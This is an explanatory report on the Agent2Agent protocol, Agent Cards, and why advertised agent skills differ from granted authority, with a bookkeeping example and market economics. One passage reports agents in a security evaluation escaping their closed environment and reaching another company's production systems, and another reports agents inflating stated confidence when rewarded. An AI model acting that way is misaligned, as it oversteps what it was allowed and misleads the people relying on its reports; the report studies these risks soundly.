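# Agent-to-agent protocols and trust in claimed skills: keeping what an agent advertises separate from what it is allowed to do

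## Agents that hire other agents, and the four questions each hire raises

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools or other agents. For example, an agent might look up an unpaid bill, compare it with the original order and write to the supplier, whereas a chatbot that only explains what a late-payment fee is would not count as an agent. Agent-to-agent protocols are published technical rules that let agents find one another, hand over work and return results, even when different companies built and run them. The most prominent is Agent2Agent (A2A). An agent that accepts work under A2A publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that describes the agent and how to reach it. Other agents use these cards to choose where to send a task.

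The agent's operator writes the card and may exaggerate a skill, invent one, or leave one listed after it has stopped working. Even an accurate card gives the agent no right to anyone's data, money or systems. Software can easily confuse the skills listed on a card with the permissions an agent has, because a skill called "pay suppliers" can be read as either a description or a permission.

### Why one agent passes work to another

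The other agent usually has the data or expertise the task needs. Google's launch post, *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025), uses recruitment as its example. A manager asks an agent for candidates who fit a job listing, that agent turns to specialised agents to source them, and after the interviews another agent helps with background checks. "Hire" is a loose word for this, since payment isn't required.

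Without a common protocol, somebody has to connect each pair of agents by hand. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chain and financial services kept writing custom code for each pairing and started from scratch with every new vendor. Connecting ten agents to one another this way takes 45 separate integrations, while a shared protocol takes ten implementations, one per agent.

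The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is better known than A2A. It connects an AI application to tools and data, such as a calculator, a calendar or a database, while A2A connects independent agents to each other. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* illustrates the difference with a car repair shop whose mechanics are agents. A mechanic agent uses MCP to run a diagnostic scanner and look up a repair procedure, because each takes a structured input and returns a structured output. It uses A2A to deal with a parts supplier's agent, because that exchange may take several turns and end in an order. This distinction does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. Jones and Blount (2026) point out in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* that the same system may offer both interfaces, and that a simple A2A skill could appear as an MCP tool.

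The *caller* is the agent that looks for help and hands over a task; A2A's documents call it the client. The *provider agent*, which A2A calls the server or remote agent, advertises skills and accepts tasks. A *skill* is an entry on the card naming something the provider agent is supposed to be able to do. Developers also use "skill" for a different thing, an installable package of instructions that extends an agent, for which "skill package" is a safer name. A *task* is a record of the work, with its own identifier and a state such as working, completed or failed.

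The A2A protocol treats the provider agent as opaque. According to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), the caller gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Companies want this because it lets them sell an agent's work without exposing how the agent does it. However, it also prevents a caller from inspecting the agent to check whether a listed skill is real.

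### How A2A came about

Google launched A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies and gave it in June 2025 to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, dates from 12 March 2026, and a small revision followed in May. On 17 August 2026 the project moved again, to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that this foundation also houses MCP.

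The Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 organizations that now back the A2A protocol, and some of its uses are large. Huawei, for example, uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, to the agents inside apps. Ghumare warns, however, that almost everything in the guides from 2025 is now wrong at the level of individual fields.

### An invoice agent with three skills

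Suppose a manufacturing company's purchasing agent has a few hundred supplier invoices at the end of the month that need checking before the finance department pays them. It searches for help and finds a provider agent run by an outside bookkeeping firm. The provider's card lists three skills: "read invoices", "flag duplicates" and "pay suppliers". The job requires only the first two. The firm has a legitimate reason to list the third, because some of its other customers use it.

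Before the purchasing agent sends anything, it (or the people responsible for it) should want to know four things about the agent it is hiring: who it is, whether it can do the work, whether it will behave, and what it is allowed to do.

*Who is this?* Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares the Agent Card to a business card. Anyone can print a business card that says "doctor", and a malicious program could publish an Agent Card presenting itself as the payment processor. So the purchasing agent checks the connection and the digital signature on the card, and both lead back to the bookkeeping firm. It now knows whose agent this is, but not whether the firm is any good. Developers who follow the second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) will verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organization that holds the signing key.

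*Can it do the work?* An honest firm can have a mediocre agent. Its staff may have tested the agent only on clean, typed invoices, and it may have trouble with the photographed delivery notes that half of this company's suppliers send. Or it may catch two invoices with the same number but miss a supplier who sends the same bill again under a new one. The signature on the agent's card is valid in both cases. To find out how well the agent works, somebody has to give it invoices like the company's own, including known duplicates, and count how many duplicates it catches.

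*Will it behave?* Even if the agent catches nearly all of them, it might upload the invoices to an outside text-recognition service to improve its accuracy, or ask a supplier for new bank details because two sets did not match. Both steps would serve the job, but the company would have forbidden them. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, describes a severe real case. In a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI gave agents the legitimate objective of solving a security benchmark. The agents found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw, escaped their closed environment and gained internet access. They reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for anything that would help them finish.

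That was a test of hacking ability, so it is poor evidence of how often a bookkeeping agent would stray. But it does show that an agent can be skilled at a task without showing restraint in how it pursues it, and here the skill made the trespass possible. A competence test that scores only the finished work would have missed the problem, or even rewarded it.

*What may it do?* Even if the agent belongs to the firm, finds the duplicates and has a long record of staying within its instructions, it is not permitted to pay suppliers from the company's account. An agent's *authority* is what it is permitted to read, change, spend or tell others to do. Authority comes from a *grant*, a decision by someone entitled to make it. In this company that person is the finance director, who has not given the agent permission to make payments.

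Permission does not improve skill either. If the finance director gave the agent the power to pay bills, the agent would be no better at spotting re-numbered duplicates, and the company would pay some bills twice.

Security engineers often divide the subject differently. Red Hat asks one question for each stage of an agent's life: whether this program is allowed to serve this card, whether the card is authentic and unaltered, and whether a given caller is allowed to talk to the agent. AGNTCY wants an agent to be able to prove, in a form another system can verify, who created it and what it is authorized to do for the current task. A computer can check every item on both lists with cryptography and a policy file, which is probably why neither list includes competence. A bookkeeping agent could therefore satisfy every item and still be incompetent at bookkeeping.

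### Authentication, authorization, tokens and scopes

Four technical terms come up constantly, and two of them look confusingly alike.

*Authentication* is proving who is at the other end of a connection or who signed a document. *Authorization* is deciding whether an identified party may perform a particular operation. The purchasing agent authenticates the bookkeeping firm when it establishes that it has reached that firm. The company's accounting system applies authorization when it lets the firm's agent open the invoice folder but not create a payment.

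A *token* is a piece of data that a program sends with a request to show that it has been given permission. A *scope* is a named limit on what the token permits. Most systems of this kind follow OAuth, a widely used web standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) divide the work in the usual way. The program requesting the data acts on behalf of the data's owner. A separate authorization server deals with the owner where necessary and issues the token, which the program then presents to the system that holds the data.

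In the invoice example, the finance director approves read access for the month's invoices, and the company's authorization server issues a token with a scope that might be called "invoices.read". The bookkeeping firm's agent presents the token to the accounting system and can then read the invoices. If the agent tries to schedule a payment with the same token, the accounting system refuses because the token has no payment scope. The Agent Card still lists "pay suppliers", but the accounting system doesn't check the card.

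### Authority runs in two directions

So far the company has been deciding what to allow the bookkeeping firm's agent. The firm also has to decide what to allow the company's agent.

The provider decides what a caller may ask of it. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a provider agent to authenticate every incoming request and then authorize it under its own policies, which may depend on the skill requested, the action attempted, rules about data, and OAuth scopes. If the bookkeeping firm works for forty companies, it must stop a caller from one company from looking up another's tasks. It may also reserve the payment skill for customers on a more expensive contract.

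The caller's side decides which invoices and credentials to hand over and how much spending power to grant, and the provider's permission to use a skill does not affect that decision. Suppose the firm tells the company that its contract includes the payment skill. The purchasing agent may now ask the firm's agent to pay suppliers, but the company must still decide whether the firm's agent may draw on the company's bank account.

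The card makes the two directions easy to confuse because it can list the scopes a skill requires. These scopes are the access a caller must have before the provider will accept a request, but a reader who sees a payment scope next to "pay suppliers" might think the provider agent holds that power. Paying the provider needs a separate arrangement, which A2A leaves to related protocols. Jones and Blount describe a restaurant's agent that orders ingredients from a supplier's agent over A2A and uses a separate payments protocol, AP2, for verifiable proof that somebody authorized the purchase.

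A2A lets the provider agent ask for authorization partway through a task by setting the task's state to "authorization required" and attaching a message explaining what it needs. Say the bookkeeping agent finishes its checks, finds 212 invoices in order, and requests a credential to pay them. Under the A2A Project's specification, the purchasing agent can refuse, negotiate for something narrower, supply the credential, or take the request to a human. It has no payment authority itself, so it can't supply the credential, but it can send the request to the finance director or turn it down. Either way, the company already has the checked invoices it wanted.

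## What an Agent Card says and how it is found

The bookkeeping firm's Agent Card is a JSON file, which means a text file made of named fields that software can read. Version 1.0 of A2A defines fourteen fields, and a valid card needs only eight of them. The firm might fill them in like this:

| Field | Required? | In the invoice agent's card |
|---|---|---|
| name | yes | "Invoice Assistant" |
| description | yes | A few sentences on what the agent does |
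| supportedInterfaces | yes | The addresses where it accepts work and the A2A version at each, in order of preference |
| version | yes | The firm's own version number for the agent |
| capabilities | yes | Protocol features it supports, such as live progress updates |
| defaultInputModes | yes | File types it accepts |
| defaultOutputModes | yes | File types it returns |
| skills | yes | "Read invoices", "Flag duplicates", "Pay suppliers" |
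| provider | no | The firm's name and website |
| documentationUrl | no | A link to the manual |
| securitySchemes | no | The ways a caller can log in |
| securityRequirements | no | Which of those logins a caller must use |
| signatures | no | Digital signatures over the card |
| iconUrl | no | A logo |

Most of the required fields describe how a caller can connect and what kind of file to send. Naming the company behind the agent is optional, so an anonymous card can be valid.

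In A2A, "capabilities" are features of the protocol, such as streaming (live updates while a task runs), and are separate from "skills". A2A enforces capability declarations to some extent. If a caller tries to use streaming when the agent's card doesn't declare it, the agent must return a specific error. Ghumare calls the capabilities field "a promise, not a wish list". A2A has no comparable error for a skill that doesn't work, so the invoice agent can miss half the duplicates and still report the task as completed.

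### Inside a skill entry

The entry for duplicate checking might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "flag-duplicates",
  "name": "Flag duplicates",
  "description": "Finds bills a supplier has sent twice, including re-numbered ones.",
  "tags": ["invoices", "duplicates", "accounts payable"],
  "examples": ["Which of these 300 invoices have we already received?"],
  "inputModes": ["application/pdf", "image/jpeg"],
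  "outputModes": ["application/json"],
  "securityRequirements": [
    {"schemes": {"firm-login": {"list": ["invoices.submit"]}}}
  ]
}
```

A skill's id, name, description and tags are required. Software uses the id to tell skills apart, the tags are keywords for searching, and the examples are sample requests. Ghumare considers the examples closer to product copy than to documentation, because other agents read the skills when deciding where to send work.

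A skill's input and output modes override the file types given for the whole agent. Here "image/jpeg" means that the agent accepts photographs, which would be true even if it misread most of them.

To meet the security requirements in this entry, the caller must log in with the scope "invoices.submit". A card can also list alternative ways to authenticate. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* page for the older 0.3 layout gives the example of an agent that accepts either an OAuth login or both an API key and a client certificate.

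### What a skill entry has no field for

A customer choosing a bookkeeper would want to know how often the work is right, but the skill entry has no field for a success rate. The firm can write "99% accurate" in the description, though a caller couldn't tell from that whether it means 99% of invoices, 99% of duplicates or 99% of the characters on the page.

The Agent Card format also has no field for evidence, such as who tested the agent, when, and on which documents. The firm could publish a test report and link to it from its documentation, but nothing in the format would direct the caller's software there.

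The entry also has no structured way to record limits other than file types. If the firm knows that its agent handles photographed delivery notes poorly, an honest employee could add a warning to the description, but this would leave less space for promoting the agent.

The entry also has no expiry date. If the firm switches to a cheaper language model in June, a skill that worked in March may stop working but stay on the card indefinitely. The version number might alert a caller to the change, if the firm remembers to update it. The A2A Project recommends that servers tell callers how long to keep a saved copy of the card, but a fresh copy can still list an outdated skill.

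Publishers can add information through extensions, which are declared add-ons with their own identifiers and settings. The firm could define an extension for test results. Most callers would ignore it, because under the protocol software should carry on without optional extensions it doesn't recognize. The firm would also still be reporting its own scores.

A2A's designers could have included more in the Agent Card, as other formats do. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes the schema behind AGNTCY's agent directory, which separates what an agent can do from the conditions under which it may do it. These conditions include the models and data sources the agent depends on, its costs and delays, and any compliance checks. A publisher can fill in these fields wrongly too, but a caller's software can at least detect when they are empty.

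A skill entry contains little, yet Google's documentation tells callers to trust it a great deal. The Google Cloud page for the 0.3 layout describes skills as actions that the agent is "highly likely to succeed at", and says clients "should have confidence" in a listed skill. The 1.0 definitions, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* reproduces, are worded more cautiously. They call skills "largely a descriptive concept" and drop "highly". But Google Cloud's *AgentCard* page for the newer layout still has "highly likely".

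None of these pages sets a threshold, and "highly likely" could mean 80% or 99.9%. The phrase makes sense as advice to the card's writer to list only what works, but a caller can't tell whether the writer followed it.

### The parts a language model reads

Ordinary software can process an address or a file type, but it can't do much with a description like "Finds bills a supplier has sent twice", so a language model usually reads that part. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) identifies the name, description, skills and provider as the four fields of the card that contain natural language for a model. The caller's software puts this text into the model's context window, the material the model works from, and the model then decides whether to use the agent.

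Extensions and login methods can also have free-text descriptions. Whether a model reads these depends on the caller's developers, since some will pass it the whole card and others only selected fields. The text is usually short. When Guirao Aguilera and colleagues extracted the fields that influence selection from 310 real cards, the text fitted within six kilobytes for more than 95% of them.

A2A relies on models here because it has no shared vocabulary for skills. One firm may call a skill "flag duplicates" while another calls it "double-billing detection", and a third might list both under "invoice intelligence". Ghumare points out that matching a task to an agent therefore takes either a model's judgment or a routing table that the caller's developers maintain. When a model does the matching, the choice depends partly on how well the firm describes its skills, and a dishonest publisher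 can write text intended to steer the model.

### Three ways to find a card

A caller can fetch a card from a standard web address, search a registry, or use a card or address that someone has configured in advance. Who, if anyone, checks the card's content depends on how the caller gets it.

The standard address for an Agent Card is the path /.well-known/agent-card.json on the agent's own domain. If the purchasing agent knows the bookkeeping firm's domain, it can request the card there. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* recommends this for public agents because the caller then only has to find the right domain. The encrypted connection shows that the file came from the firm's server, and the caller's software can check that the required fields are present, but nobody reviews the file, so the firm can write whatever it likes in those fields.

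A registry is a catalogue that callers search by skill, keyword or provider, which helps when the purchasing agent has no record of the bookkeeping firm. A2A does not define how registries work, so operators make their own rules about what to admit. Even the newer edition of *Agent Discovery in A2A* sets no standard way to query a registry.

Some operators check very little. The community-run A2A Registry sums up its policy as "We trust the agent card." Anyone whose agent publishes a valid card can register it with a single request. Every thirty minutes the registry's software checks the agent's health and updates its record of whether the agent conforms to the protocol. It would notice if the invoice agent went offline, but not if it stopped catching duplicates. (The sample registration command still uses the card's old file name, agent.json, which A2A abandoned in July 2025.)

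Other registries verify the publisher. Singh and colleagues describe the MCP Registry, which lists tool servers rather than A2A agents. Publishers log in through GitHub, a site where developers store code, and must prove they control a domain before using its name. AGNTCY's directory attaches signatures to its records so that users can detect tampering. These checks make it harder to impersonate the bookkeeping firm, but they don't test how well it does bookkeeping.

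Agents are most likely to get a real review in a company's private registry, because an employee decides which ones to list. That employee might run trial invoices through each agent first, or might only check that the supplier has signed a contract, since A2A doesn't require either check.

With direct configuration, a developer puts the card or its address into the purchasing agent's settings, so at least one person on the caller's side has chosen the firm's agent and may have tested it. If the developer saved a copy of the card, the purchasing agent won't get the firm's later corrections. If the developer saved only the address, the purchasing agent will read whatever the firm currently publishes there, including skills added after anybody last looked.

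The routes also differ in timing. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document for a possible internet standard), counts a fixed setting as discovery before a task begins and a query to a discovery service during the task as dynamic discovery. Dynamic discovery leaves a person less opportunity to look at the card before the agent acts on it.

Searching for agents by task may also become more common. *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, from the analysis site API Evangelist, describes a proposed standard under which publishers list their agents and tools in a catalogue file on their own domains. Independent services would crawl these files and return ranked results for a task, much as web search engines do for pages, but the descriptions would still come from the publishers.

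### The fuller card for logged-in callers

The bookkeeping firm may not want competitors to see everything it offers. A2A lets it publish a short card for everyone and keep a fuller one, the *extended Agent Card*, for callers who log in. The public card indicates that the fuller version exists and lists the accepted login methods. The purchasing agent obtains credentials separately, logs in and requests the extended card. It should then use that card instead of the public one until its session ends or the card's version changes.

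The firm can show different extended cards to different customers. According to the A2A Project, an extended card may contain extra skills, rate limits, quotas and settings specific to one organization. The manufacturing company might see a fourth skill, "reconcile bank statements", and a limit of 500 invoices a day. The extended card has the same fields as the public one, so the limit would have to go in a description or an extension.

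Logging in authenticates the caller but doesn't verify the firm's claims. The firm writes both the public card and the extended one. Fewer people see the extended card, so a competitor or former customer who might challenge an absurd claim on the public card can't challenge one shown only to the manufacturing company.

Ghumare warns developers not to put the public card behind the same login as the agent, because new callers could not then discover it.

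### How many cards are out there?

Two counts in 2026 looked for cards on the open web, and both found few.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 36.1 million registered domains from an index by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, and probed each one over an encrypted connection. They counted a card as valid if it contained all eight fields that version 1.0 requires. This left 310 distinct cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Two annotators read all of them for signs of manipulation but did not test whether the agents could do what they advertised.

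Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, searched a much smaller and more promising population. He collected every web host mentioned in APIs.io, a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces to their services. Of these 22,341 hosts, 20,185 answered. He found cards from 65 providers, equal to 0.32% of the hosts that answered. Of the 65, 10 passed every structural check, 14 came close, and 41 failed on something he considered basic.

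The two results aren't comparable enough to conclude that API companies are over 300 times as likely as everyone else to publish a card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues counted distinct cards per registered domain, while Lane counted providers, some of which may have several hosts in his list. A probe of registered domains can also miss cards on subdomains, where the A2A specification puts its own sample agent. Lane's list included documentation sites, developer portals and other specific hosts, and he tried the old file name as well as the new one. Fifteen of his 65 providers had a card only at the old address.

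The two counts also use different definitions of a correct card. Lane presents his checks as tests of version 1.0, but he marks cards down for using supportedInterfaces, a field that 1.0 requires. He also marks them down for lacking a web address or protocol version at the top level. According to the documentation for *a2a-protocol-types 0.5.0*, a programming library for A2A, 1.0 moved both into supportedInterfaces. A card that follows 1.0 exactly could therefore count as valid for Guirao Aguilera and colleagues but fail Lane's checks.

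So "ten out of 65" is not a reliable measure of how many providers follow the current standard. But some faults would be errors in either version. Twelve providers supplied their skills in the wrong data structure, and one card had no name. Lane's list of providers with failing cards includes the well-known companies Cloudflare and Pinecone.

Lane blames the lack of feedback, since a company can publish a broken card and never hear about it. That seems to be what happened, although tools for checking cards exist. Ghumare recommends the A2A Inspector, which connects to an agent and produces a validation report, but publishers have to know about it and choose to run it. Even the specification's own sample card lists its login requirement under "security", the field's name before 1.0, which a strict 1.0 reader would skip as an unrecognized field.

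Even a correct card may not belong to an agent that accepts work over A2A. Among the ten cards that passed, Lane found that those from Pydantic (a software company) and Phish.in (an archive of concert recordings) pointed to MCP servers. He thinks companies are adopting the card because it is the best-known way to describe their services to agents, whether or not they want the rest of the protocol.

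Both counts suggest that open discovery, in which an agent finds a stranger's card on the web and sends work to the stranger's agent, is still rare. This is compatible with more than 150 organizations backing A2A, because neither search could detect private registries, configured addresses or agents inside company networks. Most real use probably happens there, between parties that already have some relationship. That is reassuring for now, but it also means callers have had little practice with strangers' cards.

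### Earlier directories

Searchable directories of services existed long before A2A. In 2000 IBM, Microsoft and Ariba launched UDDI, a standard for listing web services so that businesses could find and connect to one another's software. Companies wrote their own entries, and in practice UDDI relied on developers to read an entry, contact the company and try the service before building on it. IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed the public registry in January 2006.

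The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body for an earlier generation of software agents, designed a "directory facilitator" that worked like the yellow pages. Agents registered their services with it and other agents searched it. Under FIPA's specification, the directory could not guarantee that a listing was accurate, and an agent could refuse to perform a service it had advertised. Unlike A2A's skill entry, a FIPA registration could have a lease time, after which it expired unless the agent renewed it. Renewal didn't prove that the agent was any good, but expiry removed listings that nobody was maintaining.

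## Why claimed skills become inflated without any attack

A card can overstate an agent's skills even when nobody intends to deceive. Agents and their developers misjudge what the agents can do. Sellers win more work by overstating a skill than by describing it accurately. And a provider can replace the language model behind an agent without updating the card.

### Agents misjudge their own abilities

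A developer drafting an agent's card might ask the agent what it can do, and a caller might ask before handing over a task. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how accurate the answers are, mostly on programming tasks, where software can automatically check whether the work succeeded.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models 1,140 short Python tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of success before each attempt. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine work contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of solving each one. The models' decisions made sense given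 their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit.

Models' estimates didn't reliably become more accurate as they got further into a task, either. When Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after every step of 499 longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on.

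In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 harder programming tasks. One agent wrote each fix, and a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the reviewers' average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the fixes were correct. Telling reviewers to look for bugs first made them less overconfident. Across the three models tested, the share of failed fixes that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%.

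However, agents don't always overestimate themselves. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked six models to predict their success on 93 easier programming tasks, and five of the six predicted too low. Both experiments included Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and a version of GPT-5.2:

| Model | Easier tasks: predicted | Easier tasks: actual | Harder tasks: predicted | Harder tasks: actual |
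|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 73% | 35% |

Actual success fell by 46 to 59 percentage points between the two sets of tasks, while the models' predictions fell by at most 16 points, and GPT-5.2's rose. The comparison is rough, because the models made the first set of predictions before starting and the second after seeing a finished fix. But their confidence seems to change little with the difficulty of the work. If so, the same self-description would be too modest for a caller with easy work and badly inflated for a caller with hard work.

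An agent's forecast of its own performance sometimes contains no information. In a probe reported in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure? (2026)*, a small untrained agent gave exactly 50% before starting each of 64 tasks.

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may judge their own abilities more accurately. But Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally did not, with the Claude family as a partial exception.

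People who write cards can also overstate an agent's skills by mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* describes agents' abilities as "jagged", meaning very good in some areas and much worse in others. A developer who watches the invoice agent interpret a complicated contract might reasonably but wrongly assume that it can also match two delivery notes.

Developers also write careless descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers (2026)* compared tools' descriptions with the code behind them. Of 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one tool whose description misrepresented what the code did. Errors clustered on particular servers, possibly because their developers reused the same templates and habits. The study covered tools rather than A2A agents, and a wrong description doesn't necessarily overstate what the tool can do. But a developer can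 check a tool's description by reading the code, which is much easier than judging how well an agent does bookkeeping.

### Overstating a skill wins work

Fradkin and Krishnan also simulated auctions that set each model's bid from its own predictions. A model paid a $2 penalty for failure, so a model that predicted more failures had to ask for more money. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had the same success rate, 80.6%. At its average prediction of a 93% chance of success, Gemini needed about 15 cents to cover the expected penalty. GPT-5.2, at 63%, needed about $1.16, more than the buyer's $1 maximum. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. Gemini also made the largest profit of the six models, about 30 cents a task after penalties.

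Gemini made its overconfident predictions before any auction took place, so the overconfidence wasn't strategic. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents raise their stated confidence when they stand to gain. Six agents each proposed a source in answer to a search query, and only two could be selected. The researchers kept the proposals and evidence fixed and asked for the confidence figures again, changing only the reward. When selection was rewarded, the agents' stated confidence was on average 22 percentage points higher than under a neutral request.

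Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the increase to 7 points, but about half of the eligible agents still exaggerated enough to cross the cutoff for selection. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration adds almost no penalty, while crossing the cutoff brings the whole reward. If the penalty's weight is $1, overstating by five points costs a quarter of a cent on average (0.05² = 0.0025), so an agent just short of selection benefits from exaggerating if the reward is any larger than that.

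The same reasoning applies to a human marketing department, and A2A doesn't impose even the small penalty.

The buyer may end up with the wrong agent. When Fradkin and Krishnan let all six models bid for 50 real tasks, the market solved 23 of them, compared with 27 when a single model assigned the work. They blamed the poor result mainly on Gemini, which bid aggressively and crowded out better-suited models. The difference could be chance, though, because an earlier run of essentially the same market solved 29.

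### The model can change while the card stays the same

When a firm switches its agent to a cheaper model, the card can still list a skill the agent no longer performs as well, and a partial switch is especially hard for customers to notice. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent gets 95% of tasks right, and a cheaper model would get 60%. If the firm quietly sends one task in ten to the cheaper model, the overall rate drops to 91.5%. Over 200 tasks, the customer would get about 17 errors instead of 10, and would have to find nearly all of them to notice the change.

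Customers who buy direct access to language models have a similar problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For? (2025)* describes how a provider can bill for one model and covertly serve another or, more innocently, reroute requests to a less busy variant when under heavy load. *API-TAIL (2026)* focuses on providers that substitute another model for only a small share of requests, because this saves money and leaves most answers unchanged.

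These customers know which model they paid for, so an auditor can compare the answers with that model's usual output. But an Agent Card has no standard field for the model, so a firm can switch to a cheaper one without contradicting its card, and the caller has no advertised model to compare it with.

### How good providers can disappear

If every card looks equally good, providers that spend money on quality may not be able to earn it back. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the economics using second-hand cars. An owner knows whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad car), but a buyer can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners drop out.

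In Akerlof's numerical version, no cars are sold, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. The cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, who won't pay $1,000 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because at any price the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer.

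When a seller says that a car is good, economists call it "cheap talk", a claim that takes no money or effort to make. Such claims can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender advising a receiver whose interests differ somewhat from the sender's. In the model, the sender reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies.

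Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the idea with a job applicant, Sally. If Sally would hate a demanding job she lacked the ability for, the employer can believe her when she says she has the ability. If she wants the better-paid job whether or not she has the ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim. If she wants to exaggerate only a little, because she doesn't want a job she can't handle, the employer can still learn something from a vague claim.

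A provider agent paid for every task it accepts is like the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless. A caller therefore has more reason to believe a card when it lists work the agent is not suited to. If the bookkeeping firm writes "not suitable for photographed delivery notes", it loses customers, so it has little reason to make that up.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the argument to agent protocols. Each provider has a true reliability *r*, the probability that its result is correct, and an advertised skill *a*, which is either listed or not. The caller sees only *a*. Listing a skill requires nothing from the provider, so an unreliable provider can publish the same card as a reliable one, and callers can do no better than treat both as average.

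Suppose a correct answer is worth $10 to a caller and a wrong one is worth nothing. Half the providers are careful and half are cheap:

| | Careful provider | Cheap provider |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 60% |
| Cost per task | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Value to the caller | $9.50 | $6.00 |
| Profit at a price of $7.75 | −$0.25 | $4.75 |

A caller who can't tell careful providers from cheap ones will pay at most $7.75, the average of $9.50 and $6. Careful work costs $8, so careful providers lose 25 cents on every task at this price, and they leave. Once callers realize that only cheap providers remain, the price falls to $6. Callers can then no longer get careful work, even though they would have paid up to $9.50 for it.

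If 60% of providers were careful, callers would pay up to $8.10, enough for careful providers to stay and make a profit of 10 cents a task. But any of them could switch to the cheap method, keep the same card and make $5.10 instead. One provider's switch would hardly affect the average, so each has a reason to switch. Mittal proves that under these conditions no provider invests in reliability, even if the price is high enough for careful providers to stay.

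In this example, losing the careful providers isn't a disaster, because a cheap provider creates $3 of value beyond its cost, compared with $1.50 for a careful one, so most callers should prefer the cheap one. This changes if a wrong answer does damage, as when the company pays the same bill twice. Once each wrong answer costs the caller more than about $4.30, careful providers are the better choice, but the market still drives them out. The lemons problem therefore matters most for work where mistakes are expensive.

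### When honest advertising pays

In Mittal's model, a provider does better to advertise honestly when sustaining an overclaim would cost more than it gains. If callers could tell careful providers from cheap ones, they would pay up to $9.50 a task for a careful provider and up to $6 for a cheap one. A cheap provider that passed itself off as careful would gain $3.50 a task, and at present it can make that claim by writing a few words on its card. To deter it, the deception would have to cost more than $3.50 a task, whether through tests that are hard to fake, compensation for failures or lost customers.

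Proof of quality also has to be affordable for honest providers. At a price of $9.50 a task, a careful provider makes a profit of $1.50, so it will still leave the market if proving its quality costs more than $1.50 a task.

### Confident wrong answers

Callers can be slow to learn which providers are bad because failures aren't always obvious. Mittal gives the example of an agent that summarizes the contract clauses on who must compensate whom. It returns a well-organized summary that mixes up the two sides. The agent hasn't crashed or timed out, and its answer is in the right format, so the caller adds it to the final document. Mittal calls this failure "confident-wrong". The agent may not have been dishonest, since it may have faithfully reported its mistaken conclusion.

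A second agent's agreement is weak confirmation that an agent can do a task, because models can make the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before any work began, whether each task would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Errors also build up when agents pass work along. Suppose one agent reads the invoices, a second matches them to orders and a third flags duplicates, and each is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent and every step has to be right, the final result is correct about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). If each agent had advertised 95%, the caller would have expected about 86%, so overstating each agent's accuracy by ten points leaves the final result about 25 points below what the caller expected.

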